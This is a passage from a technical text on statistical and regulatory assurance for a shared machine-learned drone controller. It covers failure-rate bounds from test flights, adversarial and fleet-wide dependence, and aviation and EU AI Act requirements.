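By the test-flight formula from the first section, $n$ independent flawless flights support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Supporting a rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million flawless flights.

Aviation needs far lower failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing a rate of one failure per billion hours by testing alone would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 aircraft. Authorities can certify aircraft because the design and its verification already give them strong confidence. They also need assurance for only a few aircraft over the first few months, and can extend it as experience accumulates. This approach is less convincing against attackers, who may wait until the fleet is large enough to be worth attacking.

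A run of successful flights can mislead if earlier failures are ignored. An engineer who repairs the drone after each crash and starts again will eventually get 299 successes in a row, enough to claim a failure rate below 1%, even if the repairs achieve nothing. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) therefore restricts the claim to successive failure-free tests with no other failures observed. The flights should also be independent. Three hundred flights on one calm afternoon are little evidence of how the drone will perform in a windy week. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) works out what an assessor can claim when she doubts independence. One of the worst cases for her claim is that dependence between tests makes a failure-free run likely even though the failure rate is too high.

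Tests can remove doubt quickly when a false assumption would show up in them. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails in at most 0.05% of demands. These are the highest failure probabilities compatible with that belief after a number of successful demands:

| Successful demands | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05% |
| 10 | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.057% |
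| 1,000 | 0.0504% |

The first few successes rule out the worst case, a system that always fails. After that the figure approaches 0.05% but never falls below it, because the expert has expressed no belief about smaller values. (If she also believes the system may be completely free of faults, it can fall further.)

Tests don't provide this benefit if an attacker stays away from them. Suppose the only doubt is whether someone can push the drone harder than 3 m/s². If nobody tries during the tests, the drone passes them equally often whether or not such a push is possible. By Bayes' theorem, the 1% doubt is still 1% after a million test flights.

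Test flights also measure an average crash rate, which can be far lower than the rate when an attacker chooses the conditions. Suppose the drone always crashes if a sideways gust hits it in the last half-second before landing, and such a gust occurs in one flight out of 10,000. The drone then has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 test flights without a crash. The resulting claim that its crash rate is below 0.1% is correct for ordinary use, but someone with a powerful fan beside the landing pad can make it crash every time.

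More generally, if condition $c$ occurs in a fraction $q(c)$ of flights and causes failure with probability $f(c)$, the average failure rate is $\sum_c q(c) f(c)$. A limit of $3/n$ on the average implies

$$f(c) \le \frac{3}{n\,q(c)}.$$

After 3,000 flights without a failure, the drone's failure rate in a condition that makes up 10% of flights is therefore at most 1%. For a condition that makes up 0.1% of flights or less, the formula gives no useful limit.

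The engineer can deliberately test dangerous conditions. To support a failure rate below 1% under each of 20 listed attacks, with 95% confidence in all 20 claims together, she needs 597 flawless flights per attack, or 11,940 in total. These tests don't cover unlisted attacks. A worst-case theorem covers every attack within its adversary model, including those nobody has imagined, so the flights are better used to check whether that model's limits are realistic.

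### One model in a thousand drones

Now the operator installs the same trained controller in 1,000 drones. Suppose the probability that the training data were misleading enough to make it unsafe is δ = 1%. It is tempting to read this as ten unsafe drones in the fleet. That would be about right if she had trained each controller on its own independent data:

| | Separate data for each drone | One shared model |
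|---|---|---|
| Average number of unsafe controllers | 10 | 10 |
| Probability of at least one | 99.996% | 1% |
| Probability that all 1,000 are unsafe | practically zero | 1% |

With the shared model, either all of the controllers are sound or none is. δ therefore applies to the fleet as a whole and is not a failure rate per vehicle, and comparing 50 drones would not reveal an unsound controller. Sharing also has advantages, because test flights by any drone count for the whole fleet and one repair fixes all of it. But a shared flaw could cause accidents across the fleet, and an operator insured for ten accidents might be bankrupted by a thousand.

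The same dependence affects calculations over many flights. Suppose she is 99% sure that a flight fails with probability at most one in a million. The worst-case failure probability for a single flight is again 1.0001%. The chance of completing 1,000 flights without a failure is at least 0.99 × 0.999, or 98.9%, because the 1% doubt is about one fact that is the same for every flight. If she treated the flights as independent, each with a 1.0001% chance of failure, she would get 0.004% instead. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a conservative figure for the next demand in a calculation over many demands.

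Drones in a fleet can also fail together because they depend on the same radio signals in the same place. In October 2018, 46 drones fell during a light show over Victoria Harbour in Hong Kong, and the Hong Kong Tourism Board, which organised the show, blamed jamming of their GPS signals. Such an attack tests the third assumption in the assurance case above. If two of the three position sources use satellites, one jammer disables both on every drone within range.

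When a fleet shares software, a long run without reported problems can even be evidence that the reporting system has failed. Suppose a working system flags 1% of flights for harmless irregularities, and there is a 1% chance that a software fault has disabled it throughout the fleet. After 1,000 flights without a flag, the probability of such a fault is 99.6%, because a working system would produce no flags over that many flights only about four times in 100,000. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse this effect in *Too good to be true* and find that even a surprisingly low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach.

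### What laws and standards ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. Once the Act's duties for such systems apply, providers will have to design them to perform consistently throughout their life and to withstand errors and faults, for example with backup systems. Where appropriate, providers will also need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including poisoning of training data, tampering with pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

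The article sets no failure probability or attack budget. A smoothing certificate could be evidence of resistance to manipulated inputs, but it would not meet the requirement for detection and response. The last column of the assurance case is therefore as relevant to the law as the theorem is.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 applies only indirectly to delivery drones that fall under EU aviation law. The European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules.

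Bloomfield and Rushby explain that aviation rules for large aircraft require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. A type may make up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the limit is roughly one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Because the limit covers the whole type, a fault in shared software must be counted across every aircraft that uses it. The delivery drone's 1% bound is far from meeting this limit, although an authority may accept a higher risk for a small aircraft without passengers.

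DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, relies on evidence from the development process. Developers must write both high-level and detailed low-level requirements for software at the three most critical levels, but only high-level requirements at the next level down. The low-level requirements are awkward for a neural network because developers don't write a requirement for each weight.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, uses probabilities to define its safety levels. Equipment that acts on demand is at the second level if it fails in between 0.1% and 1% of demands. But Bishop and colleagues point out that the standard contains no guidance on how confident an assessor should be that a system belongs at its level. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest lowering the claim by at least two levels when the argument relies mainly on compliance with the prescribed process.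 They also support requiring assessors to be "as confident as reasonably practicable", alongside the existing British principle of making risk as low as reasonably practicable.

An assurance case also needs a rule for updates. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* cautions against assuming that evidence stays valid after a material change to the system or its task. If the operator retrains the controller, moves it to a windier town or fits a heavier battery, the old flights may no longer represent the new ones. Unless she can show that they still do, she has to restart the flight count $n$ in $3/n$ from zero.
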